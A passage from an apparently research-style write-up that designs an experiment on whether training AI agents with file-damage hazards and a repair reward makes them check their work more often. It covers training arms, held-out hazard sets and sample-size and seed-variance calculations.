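The habit will most likely transfer only partially. An agent trained on varied file damage will probably check files in unfamiliar projects more often, since the same commands and reasoning apply. It is less likely to start checking databases or sent messages unless its training also includes examples of those.

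### A design for the missing experiment

The experiment would train copies of one model in four ways:

| Arm | Hazards during training | Reward depends on damage | Length penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | no | no | no |
| exposure | yes | no | no |
| repair reward | yes | yes | no |
| repair reward with length penalty | yes | yes | yes |

Comparing the ordinary and exposure arms shows whether encountering damage is enough to change behaviour. Comparing the exposure and repair-reward arms isolates the effect of the reward, and the final arm shows how much checking remains when the agent is under pressure to be brief. The repair reward could use the earlier penalty of 0.5 for damage and give back 0.4 for repair.

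Researchers should first train every copy of the model on the same short set of demonstrations of checking. The experimental arms should then use the same tasks, number of rollouts and number of updates. Each task with a hazard needs a matched version without it, and no prompt should mention checking. The researchers should also test the original model, to measure what the demonstrations contributed.

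The comparison should also include two cheaper alternatives. One instructs the ordinary arm to check its work, and the other runs it in a harness that automatically lists changed files. If either does as well as the repair-reward arm, developers have little reason to pay for that arm's training.

The researchers could use 20 types of hazard for training, five for choosing settings and ten for the final test. The last ten should include categories of damage absent from the other sets. They should be kept separate because when researchers use a test to pick the best of many models, the chosen model's score on that test tends to overstate how good it is. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues treated the benchmark they used to select methods as a validation set and the audits as the final test.

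The two main results would be $P_{\text{check}}$ in ordinary projects with an unfamiliar harness, and $P_{\text{repair}}$ on the reserved hazards. Repair is hard to measure in ordinary projects because a 2% damage rate would produce only about eight damaged runs in 400. The researchers should also report $P_{\text{detect}}$, $P_{\text{false}}$, $\Delta$, task success, the number of tool calls and how often the agent edits.

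For the sample size, suppose training raises $P_{\text{check}}$ in ordinary projects from 10% to 20%, counting one chosen mutating action per run. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8]}{(0.2-0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

independent runs. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so repeats add less information than new tasks. With four runs per task and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the requirement rises by a factor of $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$, to about 370. A hundred tasks with four runs each would be enough.

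Far fewer tasks would leave too much uncertainty. In Gumaan's test with 24 tasks, telling the agent not to repeat failed calls lowered the repeat rate by 17 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 44-point fall to a 12-point rise.

Two copies of a model trained the same way can turn out differently, so researchers need to train several copies to learn whether the training would work again. More test runs on the same copy can't show this. If the check rates of such copies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, including test noise, six copies per arm give about an 88% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. That means 24 training runs and 9,600 test runs in ordinary projects, before any hazard tests. Researchers could afford this with a small open model, then repeat the most informative comparison on a larger one.

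The output-swap test needs less data. About 100 saved moments, each continued once with damage and once without, would usually be enough to detect a $\Delta$ of 20 percentage points.

After these tests, the researchers should train the repair-reward copies further on ordinary tasks, with a length penalty and no hazards, and measure everything again. If the checks disappear, developers would have to keep some hazards in the training mix for as long as they train the model.
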